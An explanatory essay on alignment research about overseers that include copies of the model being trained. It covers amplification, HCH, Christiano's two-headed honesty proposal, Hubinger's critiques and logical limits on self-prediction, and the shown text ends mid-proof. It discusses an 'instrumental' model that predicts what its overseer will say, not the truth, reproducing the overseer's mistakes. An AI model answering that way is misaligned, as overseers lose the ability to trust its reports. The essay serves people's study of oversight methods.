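# Limits on a Model's Ability to Predict Overseers That Include Copies of Itself

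## What does it mean for a model to predict an overseer that contains copies of itself?

An overseer is whatever process produces the labels, scores or verdicts that developers use to train a model. The overseer can be one person, a team of annotators, a computer program or another AI model. It can also be a person who consults several copies of the model being trained and reads their replies before giving a verdict. A model that learns to match this person's verdicts is learning to predict a process that includes copies of itself.

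This arrangement interests researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their developers intend, because copies may let one person judge work that is too large for her alone. It also matters to a proposal by Paul Christiano, which assumes that a person helped by copies is harder for a model to imitate than a person working alone, and uses that difficulty to favour honest answers. Whether this assumption holds depends on logic, the computation required, and how today's language models behave, as well as on details of the set-up that are easy to overlook.

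### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for each word that might come next. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the input is "So long and thanks for", and the network gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Real models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A forward pass is one run of the network from input to next-token probabilities, with no written reasoning in between.

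Software generates text from these probabilities by sampling. It picks one token at random according to its probability, adds it to the input and runs the network again. In the textbook's example, "all" has a probability of 0.44, and if it is picked, the next forward pass gives "the" a probability of 0.77. The chance that the phrase continues "all the" is therefore 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. No other two-word continuation is more likely, yet someone who knew every probability and predicted "all the" would still be wrong about two times in three. Before sampling, then, a model's answer to a question is a probability distribution over possible texts, and two runs on the same question can produce different ones.

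### How an overseer's labels shape a model

Developers first train the language model to predict a very large body of text, then bring in the overseer. In the most direct method, imitation, the overseer writes an answer, and training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make that answer more probable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses comparisons instead. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes how people choose between pairs of answers and a separate reward model learns to predict their preferences. Developers then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. With either method, the language model learns consistent patterns in the overseer's judgments, including consistent mistakes.

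Models now supply many of these judgments. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs a dollar or more, while one from a capable model costs less than a cent. The labelling model can be closely related to the model trained on its labels. When Anthropic published a new constitution for its model Claude in January 2026, it explained that Claude ranks possible responses and that these rankings can help train future versions.

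A model's closest relative is a copy, which is another run of the same trained weights, possibly with a different prompt or random seed (the number that determines the model's random draws). Two copies share everything that training put into the weights, but one has information about the other's current work only if someone passes it the text.

*AudioRSI* (Fan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses a copy of a model to oversee that model as it answers questions about sound recordings. The model writes eight separate attempts at each question, including its reasoning. The copy, which has access to the same recording, compares the attempts in pairs, giving 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Each attempt earns its average score against the other seven, plus a reward if its final answer is correct.

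### The engineer and her three copies

Copies can also assist a person instead of replacing her. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed this in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* for tasks that no single person can judge well, such as evaluating a transit system's design. They write H for the human, X for the model, and Amplify^H(X) for the human working with several copies of X. The human splits the question into smaller ones, copies of X answer those, and the human combines the replies. This step is called amplification, and a human who judges this way is called an amplified overseer. In the full method, the model then trains on the amplified answers, and the cycle repeats.

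In a smaller example, an engineer has to judge whether a design for a road bridge is safe. She gives the drawings to three copies of a model and asks one whether the deck can bear the expected loads, another whether the materials are suitable, and the last whether the bridge will stay steady in high wind. She reads the three reports and judges the design safe or unsafe. The model in training receives the same drawings and has to predict her decision.

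The model could in principle predict the verdict by working out what each copy will write and how the engineer will react, but it can sometimes use less computation. If the design is plainly sound, all three reports will be favourable, so the model can predict the verdict without working out their exact wording. How much of the overseer a model has to reproduce depends on the case.

The copies that help the engineer may themselves have learned from an amplified overseer. If they imitated that overseer perfectly, asking a copy about wind would be equivalent to asking the engineer while she had copies of her own to consult, and the same would be true of each of those copies, and so on. Christiano calls this idealised tree HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) defines HCH using an operation Amp(M), in which a human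 answers a question with access to a model M. HCH is the fixed point of that operation, where M = Amp(M), meaning that the model gives the same answers as a human who consults it.

Nobody can build HCH. According to Hubinger, training would reach it only with infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. Each person in the tree must also pass down smaller questions than the one they received, or the questions would be passed down forever and no answer would come back. A real amplified overseer consists of one human and a few fallible copies of the model, with no further levels below them.

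Other kinds of overseer use copies differently. In debate, one copy would argue that the bridge is safe, another would argue that it is unsafe, and the engineer would pick the winner. According to Christiano and colleagues, debate differs from amplification mainly in that subquestions are answered by a debater trained to defend a particular answer to the main question, rather than by an independent copy. A panel of model judges has no engineer. Several copies grade the design and a program takes the majority verdict, so predicting the overseer means predicting only copies. Lambert mentions related techniques, such as drawing repeated judgments from a model or running answers through a tournament, which some researchers have found to give a better estimate of the true judgment.

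### Four details that change the prediction problem

**Frozen or current copies.** Suppose the engineer's copies run last month's weights. The copies then stay fixed while the model trains, and the model can learn their habits from a growing record of verdicts, much as it would learn those of a different but closely related model. If the copies run the current weights, every training step changes both the model and the overseer it is predicting. Fan and colleagues control this with a setting, T, the number of training steps between updates of the copy that judges. At T = 1, the judge is always the current model. As T approaches infinity, the judge stays frozen as a copy of the starting model. They used 200, since a judge that changes at every step may rate the same reasoning differently from one step to the next and make training unstable. Christiano and colleagues also avoided using the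 current weights. Their amplified overseer ran on an average of the model's weights over about a thousand training batches, so in both projects the overseer's copies lagged slightly behind the model in training.

The model may have to predict the exact text of the reports, the distribution of the engineer's answers, or only her verdict on one occasion. These tasks differ greatly in difficulty. Suppose a report has 100 tokens and the most likely token always has a probability of 0.9. The chance that all 100 draws give the most likely token is 0.9^100, or roughly one in 38,000, so the model has almost no chance of guessing the exact text. But if almost every version of the report approves the design, the model can easily guess what the engineer will conclude from it.

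Predicting the distribution means stating odds, for example that the engineer would say "safe" in 90 of 100 repetitions. Ordinary training favours such predictions because the penalty on each example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label that occurred. If the label is "safe" nine times in ten, the average penalty is lowest when the model puts exactly 0.9 on "safe". Labels also differ in how much information they carry. Lambert distinguishes learning from a text that a teacher model chose from learning from the teacher's probabilities over many possible tokens. A preference label may only record a choice between answer A and answer B.

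**Judging before or after seeing the prediction.** In Christiano and colleagues' scheme, the amplified overseer works out its answer without seeing the model's attempt, so the attempt cannot influence the label. The judge in *AudioRSI* must read the model's attempts to compare them, but it reads them as work to grade, not as forecasts of its own verdict. Showing an overseer such a forecast is a harder problem because the forecast can change the verdict. If the engineer finds a note on her desk with the model's prediction that she will approve the bridge, she may check the bridge less carefully, or more carefully. A correct forecast must then be a fixed point in the same sense as before, meaning that it remains correct after she has taken it into account. If she always does the opposite of what the note predicts, no yes-or-no forecast can be correct.

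Hiding the note does not always keep the prediction from her. If one of the copies she uses runs the current weights and always gives the same reply to the same input, she can give it the model's task and see the prediction in its reply.

Developers can remove the randomness from copies' replies by setting the sampling temperature to 0, which makes the software always choose the most likely token. In theory, each copy then has exactly one reply to each question, and a predictor with enough computing power could work it out. In practice, identical requests still sometimes get different replies. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains that rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of its additions. For example, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 as 0, but 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) as 0.1. The number of requests a server handles at once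 affects this order, so traffic from other users can change which token is chosen when two are almost equally likely. In the experiments in *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), this kind of noise had a negligible effect on token probabilities near 0 or 1, but a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8.

Small differences in wording may not matter to the engineer. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of stability in outputs: bit for bit, in distribution, and in meaning. Stability of meaning is usually enough to predict her verdict on the bridge, because she will not change it over a synonym. But deliberate sampling can also change the meaning. If the copy that studies wind writes an alarming report one time in ten, even the best possible predictor can only give those odds, unless it also has the random seed.

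### Two models that fit the same labels

A model can match an overseer's labels in more than one way. Christiano's *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021) describes two, for a model that learns to answer questions about the world from examples that people could answer reliably. The intended model answers by translating the relevant part of its internal representation of the situation into words. The instrumental model answers by predicting what its overseer will say. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research nonprofit, calls close equivalents of these the "direct translator" and the "human simulator".

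Consider three bridge designs, and assume that the model in training has correctly worked out how each bridge would fare.

| Design | Engineer's verdict | Intended model | Instrumental model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound in every respect | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Weak steel, which the materials report points out | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Sound structure, but the river will wash away the ground under a pier | Safe | Unsafe | Safe |

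Both models agree with the engineer on the sound design and the weak steel, so training on her labels can't distinguish them. They disagree on the river case. The engineer asked about loads, materials and wind, and none of the copies was assigned to check the riverbed. The intended model answers "unsafe" because the bridge will fall. The instrumental model has the same information about the river but answers "safe" because the engineer will say so.

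*ELK prize results*, from ARC, contains a similar case about a diamond on a pedestal. A human would observe the same thing whether or not the diamond is still there, so the human simulator answers "yes" in both cases, while the direct translator answers "no" if the diamond is gone.

Adding copies to the overseer changes the instrumental model's task. It has to predict only one person's judgment of the drawings when an engineer works alone, but when the engineer has three copies, it also has to predict their reports on loads, materials and wind, or find a shortcut to the resulting verdict. The intended model's task stays the same because it has to describe the bridge, which doesn't depend on whom the engineer consulted.

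## Why would anyone want an overseer that is hard to imitate?

The engineer's verdicts on the sound bridge and the weak steel fit the intended model and the instrumental model equally well. Which model training produces therefore depends on the training method's inductive bias, its tendency to settle on some solutions rather than others that fit the same data. Christiano's 2021 proposal tries to change that bias. He wanted to make honest answering as easy to learn as imitating the overseer, and then to favor honest answering by using copies of the model to make the overseer harder to imitate.

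### Why imitation may be easier to learn

Christiano imagines a model that receives several days of video and answers questions about what happens afterwards, such as whether Alice will take the train home tonight. People watch the later footage and answer the same questions, and their answers are the labels. As with the river under the bridge, the intended and instrumental models disagree when the model predicts something the viewers would miss, such as someone blackmailing Alice.

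The two models share most of their parts. Both need a world model, which internally represents what is happening and what will happen next, and a final stage that turns this representation into an answer, which Christiano calls a head. An intended head translates facts about Alice into words, while an instrumental head looks up in the world model what the labelers would say about her.

The lookup may take much less information to specify. A world model that can predict Alice's evening already represents people and how they answer questions, so the instrumental head only has to pick out the right prediction. The intended head needs rules that connect the world model to the meaning of ordinary language, and Christiano expects that much of this information can't be compressed.

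Christiano illustrates the difference by counting bits. Under a simplicity prior, a model whose shortest description is n bits long has a starting probability of about 2^−n, so every extra bit halves it. He supposes that the world model takes N bits (about a trillion), the intended head takes 10,000 and the instrumental head takes 1,000. The intended model is then N + 10,000 bits long and the instrumental model is N + 1,000, so the instrumental model is 2^9,000 times more probable before training on any labels.

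Christiano chose these numbers for illustration, and real training only loosely resembles a draw from a simplicity prior. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, changes the weights in small steps and can't jump to whichever solution has the shortest description. But researchers can now measure some kinds of learning in bits. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) defines a measure for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. It counts the bits needed to encode the training labels one after another while the model is still learning from them, then subtracts the bits the finished model would need. The difference measures how much predictive structure training added to the weights. As a rough test of Christiano's comparison, researchers could apply this measure to one model that learns a lone engineer's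 verdicts and another that learns the verdicts she reaches with copies of the model.

According to *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, predictable errors in the labels favour imitation, as simplicity does. An instrumental model reproduces the errors and so fits the data better than an honest model does.

### Two heads that have to agree

Christiano proposes closing the 9,000-bit gap by training a model that has both heads. Training first fixes the two heads and the half of the world model that contains nothing about how people answer questions. This takes N/2 + 11,000 bits. It then fills in the other half, accepting only versions in which the two heads give the same answers to the training questions.

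A filter like this saves bits. Choosing one of 1,024 equally likely settings takes 10 bits. If only 4 of the settings pass a test that is already part of the description, choosing one of them takes 2 bits, so the test saves 8.

In the two-headed model, the intended head already uses language correctly. The instrumental head reports whatever the people in the world model would say, so the heads agree only if those people also use language correctly, at least on the training questions. If the method filled in the people at random, almost none of them would. Christiano assumes that the chance is about the same as the chance of hitting on the intended head at random, which is 2^−10,000. The filter therefore saves 10,000 bits, and the total is

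(N/2 + 11,000) + (N/2 − 10,000) = N + 1,000.

Two identical heads agree no matter what the people in the world model are like, so requiring them to agree rejects nothing and saves no bits. A pair of instrumental heads takes N + 1,000 bits, the same as the mixed pair.

The method can therefore produce a tie at best. Christiano saw no way for it to favour the intended model, because training could always make the heads match by overwriting one with the other. This limits the savings to roughly the number of bits needed to specify the intended head.

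An ordinary simplicity bias might in principle produce the same compression without a special training method. But every time the resulting network answered a question, it would have to search for a world model that makes the heads agree, which would be far too slow. Christiano instead moved the search into training. He hoped to approximate it by alternating small updates to the two sets of weights, much as developers train generative adversarial networks, in which two networks compete.

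### The lone engineer and the engineer with copies

To break the tie, Christiano uses two labelling processes. In the "simple" process, a person just answers the question. In the "complex" process, people do their best to find the right answer. They might study camera footage, compare several witnesses' accounts and consult machine learning systems.

In the bridge example, the simple process could be the engineer working alone, and the complex process could be the same engineer working with her three copies. The developers collect a small dataset of designs that she judges correctly alone. They also collect a large dataset, which contains all of the small one plus some designs, perhaps a tenth as many, that she misjudges alone but judges correctly with the copies' help. A design with weak steel could be one of these if she would overlook the problem without the materials report. The developers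 can also add hypothetical cases by having a model generate situations in which a lone engineer would go wrong.

The head that answers questions has to fit the large dataset, but the two heads have to agree only on the small one. An imitation of the lone engineer would call the weak steel safe, which contradicts the label, so it can't be the answering head. It can still be the other head, because it judges every design in the small dataset correctly.

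An imitation of the amplified engineer is harder to rule out. It answers correctly about the weak steel and fails only on flaws that she and the copies all miss, such as the river washing away the ground under a pier. Neither dataset contains a correct label for such a flaw. Only the difference in the number of bits required can keep this imitation out of the answering head. Christiano supposes that this imitation takes 2,000 bits, twice as many as an imitation of the lone engineer.

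Each head could turn out to be intended, an imitation of the simple process, or an imitation of the complex process. In the table, "simple" and "complex" refer to these imitations.

| Answering head | Other head | Bits for the heads | Bits saved by agreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | Simple | 11,000 | 10,000 | N + 1,000 |
| Intended | Complex | 12,000 | 10,000 | N + 2,000 |
| Intended | Intended | 10,000 | 0 | N + 10,000 |
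| Complex | Intended | 12,000 | 10,000 | N + 2,000 |
| Complex | Complex | 2,000 | 0 | N + 2,000 |

The shortest pair in the table has an intended answering head, which is what Christiano wanted. It is 1,000 bits shorter than the next shortest pairs, so it is 2^1,000 times more probable than each of them under the simplicity prior.

A pair with a complex answering head and a simple other head needs separate treatment. Christiano estimated that specifying its heads takes at least 2,000 bits, though agreement between them may save some of that. The total stays above N + 1,000 only if the saving is less than 1,000 bits, so a randomly filled-in world model must make these heads agree with a probability greater than 2^−1,000. He thought this plausible because the complex process usually gives the same answer as the simple one. For example, on an easy design, the engineer reaches the same verdict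 with or without the copies, almost regardless of what kind of person she is. Still, he described the assumption as possibly "dicey".

If imitating the simple process takes s bits and imitating the complex process takes c, the honest pair takes N + s bits and its nearest rivals take N + c. The size of the intended head, N, cancels in this main comparison, leaving the honest pair with an advantage of c − s. With s at 1,000 and c at 2,000, the honest pair is 1,000 bits shorter. If c is also 1,000, the advantage disappears, and a model that answers by imitating the amplified engineer is as probable as one that answers honestly. The pair with a complex answering head and a simple other head could even be more probable than the honest pair, if describing one imitation means the other takes very few extra bits and their agreement saves any bits.

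The comparison also assumes that the intended head doesn't make the complex process much easier to describe. That assumption might be false if the amplified engineer is nearly always right. An imitation of her could then consist of the intended head plus a short list of exceptions, and the exceptions might take fewer bits than an imitation of the lone engineer.

### Why copies might make the difference

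Camera footage and extra witnesses can't provide the additional 1,000 bits for long, because the lone engineer could use them too. In a comment on the post, Christiano accepted that the simple process might as well have all the same data sources. The two processes would then differ only in how complex a judgment people make from the data. He thought amplification was probably the most important difference, as the "only scalable way to inject meaningful amounts of extra complexity".

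The reason, according to his post, is that a machine learning system can't easily "represent or simulate another model as large as itself". If a network already needs all its capacity to produce one answer, it has none left for running three more networks of the same size. It would have to do something trickier, such as "figuring out the equilibria of a game played by multiple peer models". The comment says more bluntly that, since the system "can't predict itself very well", it has to try to win a multiplayer game against copies of itself, "and we hope that's more complicated".

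Suppose the copy that studies loads and the copy that studies materials can each inspect the bridge's welds or leave them to the other. If inspecting takes effort but somebody has to do it, each copy's best choice depends on what the other does. An equilibrium is a combination of choices in which neither copy would do better by changing only its own choice. It is a kind of fixed point, like the forecasts that remain correct after the engineer has read them. This game has two equilibria in which exactly one copy inspects, and a predictor needs more information to tell which will occur.

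The original bridge example involves no such game, because the copies work independently. Predicting their reports may still take a lot of work, but the model doesn't have to reason about what the copies expect each other to do. So the argument about equilibria applies only to some ways of using copies.

A step is also missing between the difficulty of simulating a model and the number of bits in the table. The table measures the length of a description, but simulation is difficult because it takes a lot of computation. A program that calculates the trillionth digit of pi can be a few lines long and still take a long time to run. Similarly, "run these weights on the materials question" is a very short description of a copy, because the copy and the model in training share their weights. But the model can't carry out that instruction within a forward pass, so it needs a shortcut, and only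 the bits that describe the shortcut count towards the extra 1,000.

If a crude shortcut works, the model will need few extra bits. It might learn that the amplified engineer rejects designs with thin steel or long unsupported spans, without representing the copies' intermediate work. Christiano allowed for this. He thought that predicting the copies accurately might well take more bits than predicting a human alone, but not necessarily a huge number.

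He was more worried that the lone engineer might also be hard to imitate. People are too complicated to simulate in full, so the model may need similar tricks to predict her efficiently. If those tricks raise the number of bits needed to imitate her from 1,000 to 1,900, while the amplified engineer still requires 2,000, the advantage falls from 1,000 bits to 100. The proposal depends on the copies making the overseer harder to imitate than a human already is, and the post offers an intuition for this rather than a proof or an experiment.

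Christiano called his set of assumptions "somewhat-heroic" and expected few of the post's details to survive in the long run. In his next post, *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, he wrote that he didn't think his modified algorithm avoided the problems it was meant to solve. He remained fairly optimistic that some approach would, and still believed it would have to include something like iterated amplification, the repeated cycle of amplification and training.

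### How few mistakes would cancel the advantage

The intended model's 1,000-bit advantage stays fixed as the dataset grows, but the total penalty for wrong labels increases. Suppose the amplified engineer makes a mistake that an imitation of her predicts almost perfectly, while the intended model assigns the mistaken label a probability of one half. Each such mistake reduces the advantage by one bit, so a thousand of them eliminate it. If the intended model assigns each wrong label a probability of only 1%, the advantage shrinks by about 6.6 bits each time, so roughly 150 mistakes are enough.

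Christiano therefore proposed replacing ordinary imitation of labels with comparisons. The model would produce two answers, and the overseer would say which was better only when the difference was clear. He also hoped that the model could help the overseer find and understand errors.

The overseer's mistakes are harmful when the model can detect and predict them but the overseer can't detect them. One of his examples shows a harmless mistake, in which people count the chairs in a room and miss one that is hidden from view. If the model has no information about the hidden chair either, its honest answer contains the same mistake, so the label doesn't favor imitation over honesty.

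The copies in this scheme are supposed to help the engineer avoid mistakes and also make her harder to predict. These aims can conflict. Excellent assistants may help her make fewer idiosyncratic errors, which would make her verdicts more accurate but also more regular, and so easier to predict.

### Hubinger's attacks on the two-headed method

Evan Hubinger worked with Christiano on these ideas. His detailed follow-up, *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021), examines whether the two-headed method can produce a tie between honesty and imitation. He sets aside the two labelling processes, so he doesn't test the claim that copies are hard to predict. But the value of that claim depends on whether the method can produce such a tie.

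In the table, the honest pair's heads take 11,000 bits, and agreement saves 10,000 of them. If agreement saved only 8,000, the honest pair would total N + 3,000 bits and lose to a pair of complex imitations at N + 2,000. The honest pair wins only if the saving exceeds 9,000 bits. With no saving, the best honest option is a pair of intended heads at N + 10,000 bits. For that pair to win, copies would have to make the amplified engineer take more than 10,000 bits to imitate.

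Hubinger treats the problem as a contest. A defender proposes a training bias under which the honest model should do well, and an attacker looks for a dishonest model that fits the data and has a shorter description. One attack moves the entire world model into the part that the training method fills in later, and accepts only world models whose conclusions are logically consistent. This saves many bits for a dishonest model. An honest model could use the same test together with the agreement test, but the two savings might overlap. If the consistency test already rules out most people who misuse language, requiring the heads to agree saves few additional bits.

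Another attack uses the training data. If the first half of each video is enough to predict the second half, a dishonest model can reject any world model that gets these predictions wrong. This test is so demanding that it might determine most of the world model, including how people use language. The agreement test would then save almost nothing. Hubinger considers this probably the most damaging attack on Christiano's original version.

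He tries to block it by testing agreement on all possible inputs instead of only those in the dataset. But nobody would want the heads to agree on inputs that people can't understand, so the method now needs a way to recognise inputs that people do understand. This creates a weakness that Hubinger calls "rocks for brains". The training method can fill in a person who understands nothing, so the agreement test never applies and the world model passes automatically. Such a person is very simple to describe, so passing is no longer rare, and the savings disappear.

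A related trick is to fill in people whose behavior prevents complicated events. For example, the people in the world model might never choose to live for a million years, so the two heads never have to agree on what such a person would do.

Hubinger suggested repairs for several of these problems, but he had no complete method that withstood every attack. To deal with people who understand nothing, he would look for a simple definition of basic questions that people reliably answer correctly. This definition would not depend on the world model's representation of people. He thought it might not be very hard to find.

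A reader commenting on the analysis challenged the idea of an intended head. A question such as "How should I go about designing a chair?" has many true answers, and choosing a good one requires knowing what the person asking cares about. An honest head might therefore also need a detailed model of people, which would make it less clear how it should differ from an instrumental one. Christiano replied that developers could start with questions that have definite answers and compare answers to broader questions in other ways, such as debate. He was more concerned about other problems, which he thought were very likely to make this whole family of approaches fail.

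### From bits to computation

In a later discussion of *Eliciting latent knowledge*, ARC's 2021 report on getting a model to report what it knows, Christiano put less weight on description length. A reader pointed out that as a model grows, so do the AI assistants that help its overseer, and that imitating the assisted overseer should therefore require a longer description. Christiano agreed that this was possible but gave two reasons for concentrating on computation time.

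One reason was that description length may have a ceiling, since the best conclusions a human can reach by doing science may be limited in complexity, even with unlimited help. He found it more plausible that developers could keep increasing the computational difficulty. The other reason was that he usually pictured the assistants sharing their weights with the model they help to train. Separate assistants would make training more expensive, while assistants that share the model's weights add little complexity that the model doesn't already have.

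This weakens the part of the 2021 bit count that relies on copies, because copies share the model's weights. Predicting them could still take too much computation. Christiano argued that developers could use far more computation to produce each label than the model can use to predict it, because they would need relatively few high-quality labels to rule out a bad model.

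## Is it impossible for a system to predict itself?

Christiano's claim that a machine learning system "can't predict itself very well" is about degree. Logicians can prove a claim that sounds much stronger, that for any predictor, however fast and well informed, someone can build a system it gets wrong. The system runs the predictor and then does the opposite of the forecast. An overseer with access to copies of a model could in principle do the same. The proof therefore seems to support Christiano's hope that copies make an overseer hard to imitate, but whether it does depends on what the proof assumes.

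### The contrarian program

Suppose a programmer has written `predict`, which reads the code of any program that returns True or False and forecasts which of the two it will return. Anyone can then write this:

```
def contrarian():
    return not predict(contrarian)
```

The second line runs `predict` on the contrarian program itself and returns the opposite of the forecast, so any forecast about this program is wrong. The only other possibility is that `predict` runs forever without producing a forecast. A predictor that always produces a forecast must therefore be wrong about at least one program.

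A more sophisticated predictor has the same problem. It might detect the contrarian program and reverse its own forecast before returning it, but the program does the opposite of whatever forecast the predictor returns.

This is a diagonal argument, a type of proof that goes back to Georg Cantor in 1891. In an infinite table with a row for every predictor and a column for the contrarian program built from each one, every predictor fails in its own column, so these failures run down the diagonal. The rest of the table can contain any number of successes. For example, if `predict` returns True for every program, its contrarian returns False, so a predictor that always returns False is right about that contrarian.

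Alan Turing used a similar construction in 1936 to prove that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. *Self-referential basis of undecidable dynamics* (Prokopenko, Harré and colleagues, 2017) compares several proofs of this kind and identifies three common ingredients: programs can serve as data for other programs, the system has potentially unlimited space to work in, and it can perform negation. The contrarian program treats its own code as data and uses `not` for negation. It doesn't need unlimited space if the predictor always finishes by a fixed deadline.

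Wani, Perales-Eceiza and colleagues (2026) design a physical version that fits on a laboratory bench in *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control*. A single photon travels through an interferometer, which splits its path in two and recombines the paths, and one of two detectors then clicks. The predictor forecasts which detector will click, but before the photon arrives, a controller reads the forecast and adjusts one path so that the other detector clicks. The predictor's failure follows from ordinary logic, even though the experiment uses quantum equipment.

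### Why self-description is not the obstacle

The failure may seem to come from self-description. If a program stored a complete description of itself, that description would seem to need a description of itself inside it, and so on without end.

The logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that programs can avoid this regress. His recursion theorem, in the form that Wani and colleagues use, applies to any procedure h that always finishes and turns the text of one program into the text of another. For every such h, some program e behaves exactly like h(e). To build a contrarian, let h(e) be the program "run the predictor on the text e and return the opposite". The theorem then guarantees that some program does this with its own text, even in a programming language where programs can't refer to themselves by name.

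An English instruction can use the same trick:

> Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction writes out the whole instruction, even though it contains only half a copy of itself and a rule for producing the rest.

A program that has its own code can run it. Suppose developers have removed all randomness from a model's replies and want to predict how it will answer a question tomorrow. They can run a copy on that question today. This takes as much computation as answering the question, but there is no paradox, because tomorrow's answer doesn't depend on today's prediction.

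The same method fails for the contrarian program. To run that program, `predict` would have to run the copy of `predict` inside it, which would have to run the program again, and so on forever. The problem is a loop in which the forecast helps cause the event it predicts.

### From free will to computing time

Philosophers came across this loop while arguing about whether human choices are predictable. According to Takács's *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, Karl Popper argued in 1950 that physical systems face two obstacles to predicting themselves, one physical and one derived from Gödel's incompleteness theorem. He also thought that predicting another system could require the predictor to predict itself, because once the other system gets information about the predictor, its behaviour depends on what the predictor does. Popper concluded that even classical physics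 contains a kind of indeterminacy.

Donald MacKay's *On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice* (1960) considers what happens when people learn about their own future. Suppose a scientist calculates from the state of Anna's brain that she will accept a job. If Anna comes to believe this, her brain changes and the calculation no longer describes it. The scientist could look for a fixed point, a forecast that allows for this change and comes true if she believes it. But its truth would then depend on her belief, so she wouldn't be mistaken to reject it. The argument applies even if Anna isn't contrary, because it only requires that believing the forecast changes her brain.

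Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, imagines a person, the avoider, who is determined to be unpredictable and gains more by surprising the predictor than by picking the most attractive option. The avoider has all the predictor's data and enough time to work out what they imply. Suppose they imply that the avoider will choose the third of five options. The avoider reaches the same conclusion and picks another one, so the prediction is false. Scriven concludes that the data must imply either a wrong prediction or none at all. He compares this to Gödel's theorem because new information may make new predictions possible, but an avoider who also gets the information can defeat those too.

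Scriven's avoider has to reconstruct the prediction without being told what it is. This is an unrealistic requirement for people, since nobody has access to everything that another person knows about them. Copies of a model meet it almost automatically, which is how the engineer in the bridge example could discover a prediction that the developers had hidden from her.

In 1966, Lewis and Richardson replied in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* that Scriven had unknowingly assumed that the predictor and the avoider can both have enough time. The predictor needs enough time to predict the avoider, because otherwise its failure only shows that it was too slow. The avoider needs enough time to duplicate the prediction. But the time each needs depends on how much calculating the other does.

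Suppose a predictor and an avoider each have to simulate the other step by step. A predictor with 1,000 steps can finish simulating an avoider that has 900. The avoider runs out of steps before discovering the prediction, so the prediction is right. If the avoider has 1,100 steps, the predictor can't finish and has to guess. For both to finish, each would need more steps than the other. Lewis and Richardson see no reason to accept the assumption that both can finish, which they call the Compatibility Premise.

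They grant that for every predictor there is some avoider it can't predict, but deny that this establishes an avoider that no predictor can predict. In the table of contrarian programs, every row contains a failure, but no column has to consist entirely of failures. They also reject an avoider with unlimited time, because the predictor could then have unlimited time as well, and the two might go on calculating forever. The time hierarchy theorem in complexity theory is a precise result about what extra time makes possible.

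In AI training, the overseer usually has the advantage in this race. A model makes its forecast with limited computation, and developers can let the overseer run a copy for just as long, then take a little more time to reverse the result. So the engineer would have enough time to act as an avoider, though she would still need a reason to do so.

A predictor that has to announce its forecast can fail however fast it is. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a box that flashes red when fed the prediction "green" and green when fed "red". A predictor that has to feed its own forecast into the box will always be wrong, even with unlimited time and complete information about the past. An observer who sees which forecast went in can easily predict the flash.

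Philosophers still disagree about what such a box shows. Ismael concludes that even a deterministic universe can't contain a predictor that foresees everything, because that would require information about the total state of the universe, which no part of it can have. Garrett and Joaquin (2021), in *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability*, think the paradox can be resolved without ruling out such a predictor. They see the same incoherence in a friend's claim, "I correctly predict that you will have eggs tomorrow, and because you heard me, you won't." Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, considers the existing solutions inadequate.

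Takács compares two other explanations. Rummens and Cuypers argued in 2010 that the paradox needs three conditions: the predictor is in the same universe as the system it predicts, the system learns of the forecast, and the system acts against it. In 2023, Gijsbers instead traced the paradox to Turing's result about whether programs stop. Takács agrees with Gijsbers and concludes that self-prediction is objectively impossible.

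That conclusion doesn't hold for every act of self-prediction. A program predicts itself perfectly if it always answers "safe" and always forecasts that it will. Ismael also describes a predictor that is asked, "What is the answer to this question that you are about to display?" Whatever it displays is correct. So when a forecast affects the outcome, it can make itself true as well as false.

### Wolpert's inference devices

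In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) proves a limit on prediction that doesn't depend on programs or on anyone's motives. Let U be the set of all possible histories of the universe. An inference device is a pair of functions (X, Y) on U. The setup function X gives the device's configuration in each history, including the question it has to answer. The conclusion function Y gives its answer, 1 for yes or −1 for no. Each answer occurs in at least one history.

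Let Γ be any quantity with at least two possible values, such as whether the sky will be clear or cloudy at noon. The device weakly infers Γ if, for every possible value γ, there is a setup x such that in every history with X = x,

Y = 1 if Γ = γ, and Y = −1 otherwise.

For every question of the form "Is Γ equal to γ?", someone can set up the device in a way that guarantees a correct answer.

Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, gives an example with only three possible histories.

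| History | Setup X | Conclusion Y | Quantity Γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 (yes) | 1 |
| b | 2 | −1 (no) | 1 |
| c | 1 | −1 (no) | 2 |

With setup 1, the device correctly answers "Is Γ equal to 1?", giving yes in history a and no in history c. Setup 2 occurs only in history b, where the device correctly answers no to "Is Γ equal to 2?" The device therefore infers Γ. The definition counts the success with setup 2 even though it looks like luck, since that setup never occurs when the right answer is yes. Because the definition requires so little of a device, a proof that no device can satisfy it for some quantity is a strong result.

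Now let the device try to infer its own conclusion, so that Γ = Y. The question "Is your answer yes?" causes no trouble, because it only requires that Y = Y. But the device must also have a setup that correctly answers "Is your answer no?" In every history with that setup, Y would have to be 1 exactly when Y is −1, which means

Y = −Y.

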